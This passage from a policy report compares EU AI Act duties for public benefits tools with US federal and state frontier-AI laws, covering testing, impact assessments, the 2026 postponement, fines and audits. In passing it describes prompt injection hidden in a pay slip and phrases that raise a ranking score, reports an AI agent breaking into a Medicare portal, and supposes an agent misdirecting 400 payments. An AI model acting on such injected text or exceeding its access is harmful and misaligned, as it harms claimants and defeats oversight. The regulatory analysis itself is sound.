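| Translates applications | Exempt |

The exemption for summaries assumes that the case handler reads the reports. A handler with 40 files to close in a day will be tempted to rely on the summary, and if it leaves out a diagnosis, the claimant may lose her benefit.

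New York's business chatbot would probably not have been high-risk either, because it did not assess anyone's eligibility. The city would only have had to tell users that they were dealing with AI. A chatbot that tells a mother of two she earns too much for food assistance is harder to classify. The Commission says an assistant that tells loan applicants how their answers may affect their chances is not high-risk, and it could take the same view of a benefits chatbot. That guidance may change, because the classification guidelines are a draft open for consultation, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

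### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The "provider", usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must do most of the testing. The agency that uses the system is a "deployer". Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set its own metrics and thresholds, test the system against them, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

Under the Act, robustness means coping with errors and unexpected situations, including those that arise when a system deals with people or other software. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change what the system does. The Act lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The list does not name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a pay slip fits the second description. *Robustness and Cybersecurity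 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. An agency that receives a robustness score should therefore ask whether the supplier tested for accidents, attacks or both.

The Act does not explicitly require providers of high-risk systems to red-team them. A provider could hardly show that its system resists attack without attacking it, but the technical standards that should specify how to do this are late. For benefits tools and most other uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Of the uses in Annex III, only some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

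Under the Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an agency becomes a provider when it has a system built and launches it under its own name, or when it gives a general-purpose product a high-risk purpose. A housing office that uses an off-the-shelf chatbot to score applicants would take on all the provider's duties. The original company must then hand over documentation, disclose known faults and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many companies will probably rule them out, since doing so takes only a sentence in the terms of use.

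### Duties of the agency

A public body that buys a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the system and ensure any input data the body controls are relevant and representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the body has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

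Before first use, the body must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how staff will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Private bodies that provide public services such as housing or health care have the same duty, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. The body sends the results to the regulator on a standard form. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office must supply a questionnaire for this, which may be automated.

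Public bodies must register their use of the system in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider has not registered. Entries on policing and migration go into a non-public section. None of these duties requires the agency to test the system itself.

### The benefit-claims tool under the Act

Suppose a European benefits agency buys the tool described earlier that ranks disability claims for examiners. The manager's objection that the tool only sets the order of claims would probably fail. The Commission treats a very similar tool for unemployment support as high-risk because the order influences when people get their money.

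Before the sale, the supplier tests the tool on 2,000 closed claims. If the supplier has set a limit of 20 valid claims among the 400 lowest-ranked and finds 60, it must improve the tool. But it could have set the limit at 80 and passed. No regulator approves the limit beforehand, although one could challenge it later. The closed claims may also come from another country and include few handwritten records. A US federal agency has no duty to set a limit, but it must test the tool for its own intended use, which gives it a better chance of noticing that the tool misreads handwriting.

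| Point | EU agency | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the tool before use | The supplier | The agency, if necessary through the supplier |
| Resistance to manipulation, such as phrases that raise a score | The supplier must provide it | No duty to test for it before launch |
| Impact assessment | Results go to a regulator | Stays in the agency |
| Exceptions | A regulator can allow temporary use for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life | The agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver |
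| Telling claimants about the AI | Required | Not required since 2025 |
| Outside enforcement | A national regulator | None under OMB's memo |

A European claimant at the bottom of the ranking would learn that AI was used in her case. If a decision based on its output significantly harmed her, she could also demand an explanation of the AI's role.

### Adversarial testing of the largest models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU says carry "systemic risk", must conduct and document adversarial testing. The EU presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider's own staff may do the testing, and the results do not go to the agencies that use the model.

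This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released earlier. The Commission can now fine developers, including for refusing it access to a model for evaluation, according to the law firm CMS.

The 2026 amendment also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a reprint of the official text, shows that the office may enter a company's premises, order it to explain its systems and appoint outside experts. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover, and it must publish its decisions. These powers apply to a public agency only if it is also the provider, so a national regulator would still supervise most benefits offices.

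### The postponement and the 2030 date

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, and the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

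The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that compliance became more burdensome than legislators had expected because standards bodies were late with the technical standards and member states were late in setting up their regulators and assessment arrangements.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* shows the old and new rules side by side. A high-risk system already in service when the duties start is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An agency that launches a claims tool on 1 December 2027 can therefore run it for 32 months before it has to comply, while one that launches a day later must comply at once. This gives agencies a reason to rush a launch and then delay a redesign, even one that would make the tool safer.

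### Fines on public bodies

A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides to what extent its regulators may fine its own public bodies. EU data protection law gives member states the same choice, and they have chosen differently. German federal law rules out such fines against public authorities. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful use of childcare benefit applicants' nationality, which had served as a risk indicator in an automated system. If countries treat the AI Act the same way, a benefits office in one country could be fined millions for a breach that would bring no fine in another. The EU's own institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million for a banned practice, as CMS reports, and €750,000 for other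 breaches.

A fine on a public body moves taxpayers' money from one public account to another, so the power to stop a system probably matters more. Courts can also stop a system. In February 2020, in a case brought by civil rights groups and other claimants, a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to find likely benefit fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

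### Illinois, New York and California

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose such safety duties on large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models and use outside evaluators. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, adds that they must publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. They must report critical safety incidents to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency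 Standards* (2026). Employees who raise concerns get legal protection and a confidential channel, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent compliance audits every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from companies reporting on their own safety work to outsiders verifying it. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer hires the auditor, as under the White House accord, but unlike the accord, SB 315 regulates the auditor's access and the publication of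 results. A compliance audit mainly checks whether a company has kept its commitments, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but neither requires audits. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take reports of misconduct. This register would help a small government find an auditor and check for past complaints, though enrolment would not prove competence.

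None of the three laws requires a government agency to test the AI it uses. If the Illinois unemployment office gave an agent access to its payment system and the agent sent 400 payments to the wrong accounts, the office would not have violated SB 315. The developer's auditor would probably never learn of the errors, because the audits concern catastrophic risks. California's law, one of the models for SB 315, defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

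### Arguments for binding rules

Supporters of legislation argue first that it covers companies that don't join voluntary schemes. Microsoft, for example, did not sign the White House accord. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the AI Act still applies to it. State laws can also have effects beyond the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national standard, since developers operate in all three and throughout the country. This holds only as long as the three laws remain similar and Congress does not override them.

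Legislators can still define the duties too narrowly to cover a chatbot like New York's. California's reporting duty was already in force when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, but the break-in probably did not qualify as a reportable incident, because the state's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

The Dutch cases show that European law can stop a government system and penalise an agency, although the fine came after years of harm to families. By contrast, US agencies that missed OMB's April 2026 deadline faced no penalty. There is much less evidence about enforcement of the AI Act, because its high-risk duties do not yet apply and the Commission's power to fine model developers began only in August 2026.

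Binding rules should also outlast a change of government. American claimants lost their right to notice when OMB replaced one memo with another, without a vote in Congress and while the two statutes behind the memos stayed in force. The EU could postpone its duties only through a public process that took eight months and needed the agreement of Parliament and Council. That process protects against the decision of a single official, but the duties were still postponed.

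The case for independent testers depends on what the law requires. Illinois requires outsiders to check developers, while the EU lets suppliers of benefits tools check themselves. An agency can therefore be left with no independent evidence even when a law applies, and it may learn more by paying for an outside test.

### Arguments for voluntary and purchasing measures

Voluntary measures and contracts take effect faster than laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for benefits tools will start more than six and a half years later. Illinois's audits begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. GSA took seven months to put its contract clause into force, and the accord's signatories promised to hire external auditors within about three months. However, the minimum standards for the accord's controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors,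 so the first auditors may start work without knowing which standards to apply.

Another argument for voluntary testing is that the NSA knows about attacks it cannot describe in a public regulation, and developers may be more willing to show unreleased models to an agency that cannot punish them. Five developers have agreed to let the federal centre test their models, although three of them joined only in May 2026. But the NSA would have the same expertise under a compulsory review, such as the one in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, so the argument supports giving the NSA a role more than it supports letting developers choose whether to take part. The EU has more difficulty getting this expertise, because national security remains with its member states and the AI Office may have to hire outside experts.

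The strongest argument against detailed legislation is that it is hard to update. The Commission drafted the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, so legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the text still does not mention AI agents. OMB and GSA both rewrote their own texts within about a year. EU legislators foresaw the problem and left technical detail to standards bodies, which can revise a standard without a new law. But the standards were late, which became one of the main reasons for the postponement. An interim test method would have let the duties start on time, though suppliers would have had to adapt when the standards arrived.

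Critics of binding rules also expect them to produce formulaic tests, because a company that fears a fine will do only what the form requires. The EU's automated questionnaire could encourage this. But voluntary testing can be just as superficial, as New York's one-page summary of its red-teaming suggests. A European agency will at least have to send its completed questionnaire to a regulator, who can ask questions but does not have to approve it.
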